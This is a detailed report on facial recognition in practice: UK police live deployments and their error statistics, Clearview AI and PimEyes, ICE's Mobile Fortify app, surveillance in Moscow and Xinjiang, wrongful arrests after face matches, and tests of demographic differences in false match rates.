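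Surrey's register shows the problem more clearly because it has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, both true and false. For Woking in April 2026, for example, it lists three alerts as "true" and "confirmed" and one as "true" but "unconfirmed". The register also contains mistakes. The Woking deployment ends half an hour before it starts, and for Guildford on 29 May the register gives a total of two alerts but lists two as confirmed and two more as unconfirmed. Two consecutive deployments in different towns show exactly 5,951 faces, which looks like a copying error. These errors do not change the number of recorded false alerts, which is zero throughout, but they make the face counts less reliable.

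### Peterborough: ten alerts from 56,534 faces

Cambridgeshire Police first used live facial recognition in Peterborough in 2026. McMillan reports that the cameras scanned 56,534 faces in two six-hour operations, in May and June. Elworthy (2026), in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, rounds the total to 56,000. The watchlists held 579 and 577 people. The system raised ten alerts. Police confirmed nine as matches and recorded no confirmed false alerts. Four arrests or other disposals followed.

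The tenth alert is unexplained. The person may have walked away before an officer reached them. This alert affects some error rates more than others.

| If the tenth alert was | False alerts per face scanned | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% |
| False | 0.0018%, or 1 in 56,534 | 10%, or 1 in 10 |

Even ten correct alerts out of ten would be weak evidence of how often future alerts will be right. A system whose alerts were wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right in about 6% of ten-alert trials (0.75 to the power of 10).

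The small watchlist also made false alerts unlikely. If false alerts rise in proportion to the size of the list, NPL's limit falls to about 1 in 104,000 for 578 people, or an expected 0.5 false alerts among 56,534 faces. Peterborough's record is therefore roughly in line with the NPL test, whether or not the tenth alert was correct.

The police records do not show how often the system missed someone on the watchlist. Suppose the nine confirmed alerts were for nine separate appearances by people on the watchlist. The records would look the same in each of the following cases.

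| Hit rate | Appearances by wanted people | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | about 10 | 9 | about 1 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 20% | 45 | 9 | 36 |

To choose between the rows, the police would need to know how many times people on the list had passed the cameras. They might learn of a few afterwards, for example from CCTV in an investigation or from a suspect who admits having been in town. They couldn't find the rest by searching the recordings with the same software, which would tend to miss the same faces.

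A deployment with no alerts is even less informative. Hertfordshire Police scanned 13,042 faces at a music festival at Hatfield House in May 2026, with 1,109 people on the watchlist, and got no alerts. Five of Surrey's 17 deployments also produced none. Perhaps nobody on the watchlists came, or the cameras were badly placed. Police could tell which by sending a few volunteers past the cameras each time. If the system recognised none of them, it would clearly have a fault.

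### Faces scanned for each arrest

The number of faces scanned per arrest varies greatly between forces. The Surrey row counts only arrests listed in the register as the direct result of an alert.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | Recorded false alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 | about 3,100 |
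| Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | not given | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Essex, NPL evaluation | over 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 57 | about 6,200 |
| Surrey, November 2025 to June 2026 | 263,548 | 36 | 0 | 5 | about 53,000 |

These ratios can't be used to rank the software's accuracy, because the Met sends its cameras to high-crime areas, where more passers-by are likely to be wanted. A force can also raise its arrest count by putting more people it has grounds to arrest on its watchlist. Surrey's alerts more often led to checks on people under court orders (12 times) or to voluntary interviews.

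Surrey also lists what officers did during deployments without the software's help. They made seven arrests this way, compared with five from alerts. In Woking in November 2025, the cameras raised no alerts, but officers arrested someone for rape and theft. If Surrey counted every arrest made during a deployment, its total would rise from five to 12. The number of faces scanned per arrest can therefore be compared between forces only if they attribute arrests in the same way.

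Results also vary within a force. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces and made 117 arrests in 2024 and 2025, according to a Guardian report quoted in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). That is about 19,000 faces per arrest, three times as many as in the deployments that NPL evaluated, so those deployments may not have been typical. One result published by Essex Police shows 11 alerts from 12,566 faces, all correct by the force's count, and no arrests.

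### Who is on the watchlist

British forces make a new watchlist for each deployment. The Met compiles its list no more than 24 hours beforehand. In Norfolk, a senior officer has to approve the criteria, which must relate to a particular operation or policing objective.

The size of police watchlists varies more than tenfold between forces. Peterborough's lists had fewer than 600 people, one in Essex had 2,305, and Surrey's ranged from 7,497 to 8,124. With the same software and threshold, a passer-by in Surrey would be about 14 times as likely to trigger a false alert as one in Peterborough.

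Most people on these lists fall into two groups. Some are wanted by the courts, or by the police as suspects. Others have served a sentence or received a court order and must obey conditions, such as a ban on contact with children. For the second group, an alert lets officers check whether they are complying. In February 2026 the Croydon cameras picked out a registered sex offender, and officers found that he was messaging a child under 16 and had indecent images on his phone. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. Many others in this group turn out to be complying, including two registered sex offenders flagged in Peterborough in May, as CambsNews reported.

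Watchlists can include people who are not suspected of anything. Norfolk Constabulary's public page on live recognition says the force may search for missing people at high risk, victims of crime, and people who may have crucial information about a serious crime. A match could save a missing person's life, but the policy also lets police search a crowd for someone's face because that person may be a witness.

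Police watchlists can also include children. Hills, in *BCH Equality Impact Assessment*, writes that an officer of at least superintendent rank must authorise each Cambridgeshire Police deployment, and that the application must give details of any proposal to include children, especially those under 13. The officer also considers whether the photograph is current. Children as young as 10, the age of criminal responsibility in England, can have custody photographs, while pictures of missing children may come from family or friends.

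Hills acknowledges that the software is less accurate for young children and that old childhood photographs raise the risk of a miss. Checking a photograph's date reduces the risk from old pictures but can't do much about the lower accuracy for young children. The system may therefore work worst for the missing young children police would most want it to find.

### Ports, stations and council cameras

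Liberty Investigates reported that police cameras scanned 4.7 million faces in a single year, apparently 2024. By May 2026, 13 forces in England and Wales had used live face recognition, according to a Guardian count that McMillan quotes. That month the Met used it at a protest for the first time. In August, British Transport Police began a trial at London Underground stations, starting with Victoria.

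Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, has also adopted live facial recognition. Its written policy, *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, uses the same definitions as the police. A government table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, records what was probably its work at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries to Ireland. Over three days and ten sailings, the system detected 2,038 faces with one camera, compared them with a watchlist of 1,942 people at a threshold of 0.64, and raised no alerts. Later that month, officials used two cameras for 48 minutes with 4,867 people on the watchlist, and again there were no alerts.

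Local councils have enabled facial recognition on the most cameras. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found through freedom of information requests that North Tyneside had enabled it on 193 cameras and Preston on 130. Neither council had consulted the public. New CCTV cameras often come with the software built in, along with functions such as weapon detection, and councils can choose which to switch on.

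North Tyneside runs watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. A council document lists several purposes, including searching for vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity". Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, so a resident may pass one every time they go home, while someone in Croydon would pass active police cameras only on days when police are using them.

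Preston told Liberty Investigates that it used a watchlist on only one camera, to look for people banned from the town hall. The camera is in a centre where residents get help with welfare and benefits. The number of cameras with the function enabled therefore overstates how many are currently used to search for people, though a council could extend a watchlist to more of its cameras without installing new equipment. Lancashire Police can view Preston's live feeds during an investigation.

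Other councils are at earlier stages. Harlow announced a network with facial recognition in June 2026. In 2025, Hammersmith and Fulham, in west London, announced plans for live recognition at ten busy places, but the cameras were not operating by August 2026. Three more councils told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not. The public can usually look up the date, watchlist size and number of alerts for a police deployment, but compiling even a list of the places that use council cameras has required freedom of information requests and follow-up questions.

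According to Big Brother Watch (2026), the Met also began a trial of handheld, operator-initiated face recognition with 100 officers in November 2026. The group objects that officers can scan people's faces without consent. Counting the faces scanned would reveal little about these searches, because an officer chooses each person. A useful record would include why the officer took the photograph and whether the search returned the right name or a wrong one.

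## Cases of people identified without their knowledge

Covert identification often starts with a photograph of a stranger, whereas police using a watchlist look for known people in a crowd. Police officers, immigration agents, students and anonymous harassers have all photographed strangers and searched for their names. News reports also describe prototypes, sales pitches and accusations from lawsuits, which are weaker evidence because they may not involve any real search.

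### From a face to a name

Clearview AI, the best-known supplier, builds its gallery with crawlers, programs that visit public web pages and copy the faces they find. According to the British tribunal judgment *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), Clearview stores a template of each face, and a customer who uploads a photograph of an unknown person receives a report with the matching pictures and related data.

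The name usually comes from the web page where Clearview found the picture. These pages can also reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion, as Judge Hamilton (2026) notes in *In re Clearview AI*, a US appeals court decision. A government that searches its own passport or visa photographs doesn't need a web page to find the name, because each record already includes it.

When the software compares a new photograph with the stored templates, its tolerance of turned heads, ageing and blur determines whether a snapshot from across the street is good enough to search with. Errors after this comparison come from the records. ID Tech Wire's profile *Clearview AI* mentions search results that showed a different man and his family, which then became linked to a person named Sant in US Homeland Security databases.

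A web gallery may also contain many pictures of one person at different angles and ages. A Clearview search for Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, found 160 photographs, including some she didn't know were online, according to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*. NIST's tests with a single portrait per person may therefore understate how easily such a search finds people with many pictures online.

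The size of the gallery also creates problems for storage and search. At the template sizes NIST measured in 2019, 70 billion templates would take up 7 to 280 terabytes. To search that many quickly, software typically uses an index instead of comparing the probe with every template.

Even at a false match rate of 1 in 10 billion, a search of 70 billion pictures would return about seven false matches on average, if the comparisons were independent. Several of them might show the same lookalike. An investigator has to treat the results as leads and check them against the linked pages.

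### Clearview's gallery and customers

Clearview's gallery has grown about sevenfold since 2022, by the company's own count. The American Civil Liberties Union's statement *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* gives a figure of more than 10 billion faceprints for that year. The gallery reached 40 billion images in November 2023 and 50 billion by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. By autumn 2026, Biometric Update's company profile put it at over 70 billion. The number of people is much smaller, since one person can appear in hundreds of pictures.

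The public learnt about Clearview from a New York Times investigation in January 2020. Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. One was the department store chain Macy's. People suing Clearview say Macy's searched the database more than 6,000 times, according to *AI Privacy Settlement Vacated, Remanded For Lack Of Separate Class Counsel* (2026). They also allege that Clearview gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

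Ukraine has used Clearview's software to identify Russian soldiers, and GZERO Media lists public defenders among the company's customers. Hamilton omits both in writing that Clearview now sells only to US federal and state agencies and their contractors.

In 2022 the New York Times reported on a Florida man charged with vehicular homicide who said he had been the passenger. A stranger had pulled him from the wreck, and a police body camera had filmed the stranger's face. The man's lawyers used the footage to search Clearview and found the stranger, who confirmed the man's account, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The witness did not know that anyone was looking for him, but few people would call the search an abuse.

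In 2024, police in Evansville, Indiana, discovered through an audit that an officer had misused Clearview to look people up for personal reasons, entering real case numbers to justify the searches. The officer resigned.

*U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (ID Tech Wire, 2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) signed a contract with Clearview AI in February 2026 for what the agency calls tactical targeting and "counter-network analysis". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already had a contract worth $9.2 million. The contracts show that the agencies bought access, but not whom they searched for.

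Clearview is also testing a tool called InquiryIQ, which takes a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. Lacsina calls it experimental in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. The tool would automate work that an investigator now does by reading the linked pages. A wrong match could produce a detailed file on the wrong person before anyone had checked the face.

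### Fines, settlements and appeals

The main limit on Clearview in the United States comes from its 2022 settlement with the ACLU. An Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face data. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with that law. The restriction applies nationwide, but only Illinois residents gained a way to opt out of searches.

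A separate class action sought compensation for everyone in the database. Clearview didn't have enough money for a large payment, so in 2023 the two sides agreed on something close to a 23% stake in the company. The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold, or could demand 17% of revenue instead. Clearview did not have to delete any pictures or stop collecting them. The Record reported that 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the deal, partly because it did too little to prevent future harm.

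A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026. The judges objected to how the parties had divided the money, though not in principle to a payment in equity or to the lack of restrictions on Clearview. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares, residents of California, New York and Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. Nobody had represented the last group separately. The case is now back in the lower court, where the parties can negotiate a different deal.

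European regulators have tried to stop the scraping itself. In May 2022 the British data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A first tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to do either, reasoning that Clearview's work fell outside European and British data protection law because its customers are foreign police and security agencies.

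Williams and colleagues overturned that ruling in October 2025. They held that the law on monitoring people's behaviour covers automatically collecting and storing data for possible later use, even if nobody is watching. They sent the case back for a decision on the fine, but Clearview then won permission to appeal.

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview was still arguing in October 2026 that its search engine does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Deleting only British faces may be difficult because a photograph seldom shows where someone lives.

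Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in September 2024 and banned the use of its service in the Netherlands. In the Czech article *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová describes the Clearview case as a test of whether Europe can enforce its data protection law, and thinks the test is going badly. Clearview's gallery has kept growing throughout these disputes.

### Search engines open to anyone

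PimEyes sells face search to the public. *Face recognition for the masses*, an early account, put its gallery at over 900 million face images, less than a tenth of what Clearview had in 2022. The company says it helps people monitor their own presence online, but users can upload a picture of someone else. Michigan Public (2023) reported that critics called PimEyes a tool for stalkers and for collecting images of children. A search by the station also returned pictures of unrelated people.

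A Russian case from 2016 provides firmer evidence of harassment. FindFace, made by NtechLab, let anyone search profile photographs on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Users of an anonymous message board searched with pictures of women who had appeared in pornography, found the women's real accounts and sent the pictures to the women's friends and relatives. The case is known because the harassers announced what they were doing. A stalker who finds an address and tells nobody may leave no evidence that the victim can see.

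### Camera glasses

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how easily a camera can be connected to a face search engine. They wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which look like ordinary glasses, and streamed the video to Instagram. Their program picked out faces and searched for them on PimEyes. A language model read the resulting web pages to find a likely name, and a people-search website supplied a home address, phone number and relatives. The program then sent these details to the student's phone.

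In their video, the students greet strangers on public transport as if they had met before. They didn't release the program, and they published instructions for getting removed from the databases. The demonstration shows that the method works on some people, but estimating how many would require testing it on a random sample of passers-by and reporting the failures.

Products have moved closer to this since then. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning face recognition for its glasses, internally called "Name Tag". The glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that a hobbyist had disabled it for about $60. Neither report documents a case of a stranger identifying someone with an ordinary pair of glasses.

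### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers have been able to run face searches on their phones since 20 May 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory*. The app, Mobile Fortify, sends a photograph to Customs and Border Protection, which runs matching software from the Japanese company NEC and returns possible matches with biographical details. The app can also read fingerprints and identity documents.

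The public found out a month later, when 404 Media published *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, based on leaked emails. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* records that ICE had told officers in its deportation branch to use the app on people whose identity they didn't know.

ICE's facial recognition app searches a gallery of about 200 million images, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group Just Futures Law, lists passport and visa photographs, pictures from airports and border posts, and portraits from schemes that let travellers skip queues. People supplied many of these pictures to cross a border, and officers now search them to identify people on the street.

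Some of the searches are done openly. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street* describes a video, apparently from Chicago, in which Border Patrol agents stop two boys on bicycles and ask one for identification. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, January 2026) reports that agents scanned teenagers outside an Illinois high school. People in such encounters can see the phone, but Just Futures Law notes that DHS does not let them refuse. DHS keeps the new photograph and the location where it was taken for 15 years, even when the search finds no match.

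Errors have serious consequences because ICE has called a match a "definitive" determination of immigration status. According to Just Futures Law, officers may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts the match. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that the app had returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. With 200 million images to search, limiting false positives to one search in 1,000 would require a false match rate of about 1 in 200 billion, if the comparisons were independent. Such a strict setting would miss many genuine matches with street photographs.

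DHS reported in January 2025 that its operational face recognition systems worked more than 99% of the time on average. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition* lists the eight uses covered, most of which are identity checks on travellers. The list does not include ICE's Mobile Fortify app, which came into use four months later. In its 2025 inventory, DHS listed the app as deployed, although testing, an impact assessment and an appeals process were still in progress. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and its allies objected that ICE had not carried out a privacy assessment specifically for the app.

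Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026. They argue that keeping citizens' face data for 15 years creates a biometric register without warrants or consent, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Smart Cities Dive reported that DHS called the lawsuits by Illinois and Minnesota "baseless".

404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants* revealed that CBP had also released a separate app, Mobile Identify, for local police forces that work with ICE. The app reportedly shows officers an instruction to release the person or contact ICE, but no detailed information. It later disappeared from Google's app store.

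In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) described a plan for another app. The app could reach over 1,200 departments in 32 states, with a database of 250 million images, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access to an ICE face recognition app.

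### Private cameras in New Orleans

The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that Project NOLA, a private non-profit group in New Orleans, had more than 200 cameras with face recognition on homes and businesses. From early 2023, its software compared passers-by in real time with a watchlist compiled partly from police mugshots and sent alerts to officers' phones. The newspaper linked the cameras to at least 34 arrests.

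A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, and required trained examiners at a state centre to review the results. The live alerts bypassed that review, and police left these cases out of the reports they had to give the city council. The police superintendent suspended the alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper began asking questions.

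Project NOLA kept its cameras running, and in May 2025 they helped police catch one of ten men who had escaped from the New Orleans jail. That search had an obvious public purpose, but the same cameras had by then been used for two years to check the faces of everyone else who walked past.

Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition*, describes a proposal that could spread such searches to more places. Flock, a US company known for cameras that read number plates, does not offer face recognition. Another company wants to add it to Flock's cameras, but so far has only pitched the idea to police.

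### Protesters on the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. The authorities did not say openly how they had found him, but the European Court of Human Rights later accepted that they had used face recognition.

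Police can use a retrospective search to name the person in an online picture and live cameras in stations to find them. Reuters examined more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in March 2023 that Moscow's cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some people in the metro before a protest had begun.

People with access to the cameras have also sold the results of face searches. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, paid a seller about 16,000 roubles to look up her own face. She received a list of places where Moscow's cameras had recorded her over the previous month. A stalker with a photograph of her could have bought the same list.

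### Systems aimed at Uyghurs

Police in China have used face analysis to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the western region of Xinjiang. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether people were Uyghurs. Software like this classifies a face by appearance, without identifying the person. It can still lead police to visit someone it has mislabelled, and even when the label is correct, it singles the person out for their ethnicity.

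Other systems in Xinjiang do identify individuals. In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese face recognition company. It contained the names, identity card numbers and addresses of more than 2.5 million people, and millions of location records from a single day. That year Human Rights Watch also examined a police app used in Xinjiang. The app was part of a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources and flagged people for officers to investigate, sometimes for something as minor as using too much electricity.

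In 2020, the research group IPVM found a document showing that Huawei and the face recognition company Megvii had tested a "Uyghur alarm" in 2018. Huawei said that this was only a test and that nobody had used the feature in practice. The document is weaker evidence than the reporting from Sanmenxia because it proves only that the companies tried to build the feature, while the reporting concerns actual use by police.

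### Why so few searches become public

People can't complain about a search they don't know about, and organisations often have little reason to announce one. Police at Nashville's airport have used Clearview since May 2020. Pipitone reported this only in September 2026, after a spokesperson confirmed it, in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs had already been using Clearview for months when it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations, according to Kimery (2026) in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*. Neither use was necessarily improper, but even defensible searches can go undisclosed for years.

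Other searches come to light because something went wrong, for example when officers arrest the first match without investigating. Guariglia (2025) criticises this practice in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*. Correct matches attract less attention, especially if police later find other evidence and build the case on that. A search that finds nobody may leave only a log entry.

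The known cases therefore can't be used to calculate how often covert identification happens, how often it succeeds or what share of it is abuse. Just Futures Law reports that federal agents have used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times, but some people may have been scanned several times, and the total doesn't show how many scans returned the right name. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because journalists in the United States can request public records and read court files, while much of the evidence from Xinjiang comes from leaks and an unprotected database.

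## Cases of mistaken matches, and who is mismatched most

Wrongful arrests often lead to lawsuits, and the court files record how each mistake happened, step by step, from the photograph to the jailing. Police search for some groups more than others, so finding out which groups the software confuses most requires controlled tests rather than court files.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The shop's camera filmed him in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a still from the video to search a state database that includes driving licence photographs. According to the New York Times, the search returned 243 candidates ranked by similarity. An old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, came ninth, and the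 examiner judged it the best match. The report to Detroit police included a warning that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

Detectives put Williams's picture among six photographs and showed them to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had not seen the theft, only the video, and she picked Williams. Police used her choice to get a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He held the still next to his face to show the detectives that it was someone else. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

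Every step relied on the same bad picture. The contractor compared Williams with the video that had produced his name, so her agreement with the examiner was not independent confirmation. A search of millions of photographs finds people who resemble the person in the probe image, so a witness is much more likely to pick an innocent man found this way from a line-up than one chosen at random. If the thief had no photograph in the database, all 243 candidates were wrong. Only separate evidence, such as where Williams was that day, could have tested the match.

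Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows one.

### Shaun Thompson in London

The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), from Shaun Thompson's unsuccessful challenge to the Met's policy, describes how he was mistakenly matched near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group supporting young people affected by violence, walked past a live camera, and the system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He says he was left distressed, angry and afraid of being wrongly identified again.

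Thompson wasn't on the watchlist, but he looked like a man who was, and that was enough to cause the error without a blurred still or a careless line-up. A false match with a relative is also hard to clear up on the street, because a shared surname can look like confirmation.

### Why relatives match

Networks learn to ignore the differences between photographs of one person taken in different light or a few years apart, and the differences between close relatives can be just as small. In searches of 12 million mugshots, some pairs of photographs of different people score as high as pairs of the same person, and Grother gives twins and siblings as one reason.

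The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the software behind the Police National Database with 401 volunteers, including a pair of identical twins. According to its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the software never misidentified one twin as the other, but comparisons between them gave scores in the normal range for two pictures of the same person. NPL left these comparisons out of its false positive rates.

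The two results are compatible. If both twins are in the gallery, the right one can still score slightly higher. If only one is there, a search using a photo of the other has no better match to rank above the wrong twin, and a threshold strict enough to prevent the false match would also reject many genuine ones.

About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, by Grother's figures, and ordinary siblings are far more common. He thinks people may do better than software on twins and siblings if the pictures are good enough, because a person can find a small mark that appears in only one of the pictures.

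### The known arrests

In January 2025 the Washington Post counted eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face search, nearly all of them Black. That count is a minimum, since some suspects never learn that police used the software. The Post also found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people identified this way without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

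Some mistaken matches start from images other than poor CCTV pictures. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 after the software matched him to the photograph on a fake driving licence that a thief had left behind. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as having been in a bank that police were investigating, but he had gone there to deposit a genuine cheque.

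More cases have emerged since that count. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search produced his photograph and the victim picked it. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over a bank fraud in North Dakota, until bank records showed she had been at home. In Britain, the Guardian reported in February 2026 that Thames Valley Police had arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes after a retrospective face search. The force said officers had made their own visual comparison.

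| Person arrested | Probe | Who endorsed the match | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Dim CCTV still, face shaded by a cap | Examiner, then a contractor who had seen only the video | A video he had posted from his car at about that time |
| Nijeer Parks | Photograph on a fake licence | Police | He was about 30 miles away |
| Trevis Williams | CCTV still | Examiner, then the victim | Height, weight and phone location |
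| Angela Lipps | Bank video | Detective | Bank records from Tennessee |

In each of these four cases, someone checked the match by eye and accepted it. The last column lists evidence of a different kind, which police could have looked for before the arrest.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live face recognition in hundreds of US shops between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of failing to prevent harm to customers. The FTC reported thousands of false matches, according to NIST's guidance on false positives.

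Rite Aid's watchlist held tens of thousands of people whom staff suspected of theft or other trouble. Many of the pictures were poor stills from shop cameras or snapshots from employees' phones. According to the FTC, one person's entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Deng and colleagues' finding that unrecognisable faces resemble one another helps explain this. An alert could include instructions to follow customers, order them to leave or call the police. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

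The FTC said that false matches were more likely in areas with large Black or Asian populations, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security, so no court tested the evidence. When a shop wrongly throws someone out, there is no arrest record, so these errors are probably even more underreported than wrongful arrests.

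### False matches by country of birth

In 2019 NIST published a study of nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. False match rates varied much more between groups than miss rates did. Many algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times as high for people born in West Africa or East Asia as for people born in Eastern Europe. False match rates were also generally higher for women than for men. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explain part of the gap.

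Better cameras won't close the gap in false positives between demographic groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, even in pristine pictures. A network trained on few faces from a group may also fail to learn the details that distinguish people in that group.

Grother's June 2026 talk gives false match rates for one Innovatrics verification algorithm at a single threshold, with a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000. All the comparisons in this table are between men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country.

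| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

Two Ghanaians were about 15 times as likely to be falsely matched as two Poles. A Ghanaian and a Nigerian were falsely matched about once in 2,400 comparisons, while the rate for a Ghanaian and a Pole was one in a million, the lowest on the scale. A developer who measures false matches between random strangers therefore gets a misleadingly low rate, because most of those pairs differ in sex, age or ancestry.

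How often a group is mismatched also depends on the make-up of the gallery. In an example from NIST's search tests, East Asian women triggered false positives about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, and West African women about 19 times as often. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all the false matches were with women from the same region, and each woman had about the same number of pictures, the false-match rate per comparison was roughly 60 times the Eastern European rate for East Asians and 50 times for West Africans, and almost all of the tenfold difference between those two groups came from the make-up of the gallery.

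Systems usually have one fixed threshold, NIST notes, because they can't adjust it to the person in the probe image. In theory, an operator could use a different threshold for each group.

### Live cameras in Britain

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) also compared groups when it tested the Met's NEC software with planted volunteers. ID Tech reports that, at the Met's threshold of 0.6, the system found fewer of the Black women on the watchlist, but the difference was not statistically significant.

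The National Physical Laboratory later ran footage from that test through the Corsight software that Essex Police use. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives results for a watchlist of 180,000 images, which is far larger than real ones so that rare errors show up. The last two columns show the false positive identification rate.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alerts | Black women | White people |
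|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold removes the disparity because scores between strangers have an upper limit in a test of this size. That limit is higher for Black women than for white people, but a threshold above both produces no false alerts for anyone. However, raising the threshold also makes the system miss more wanted people, with the share missed rising from about 6% in the top row to 17% in the bottom row.

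NPL calls the software equitable at a setting of 55, which police have used, because the differences between groups there are not statistically significant. But the test produced only seven false alerts, so it was very unlikely to find a significant difference. The alerts came from one Black woman, one Black man and one Asian man. NPL's averages imply that the woman triggered five of the seven, on half of her ten walks past the cameras. One person can therefore be affected more often than the average rate suggests.

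Watchlist size also affects whether the system meets the suggested limit on false alerts. The College of Policing suggests that fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 should trigger a false alert. At a threshold of 50, NPL expects about 1 in 370 Black women to trigger one when the watchlist has 18,000 images, which exceeds that limit, and about 1 in 3,700 when it has 1,800 images, which is within it.

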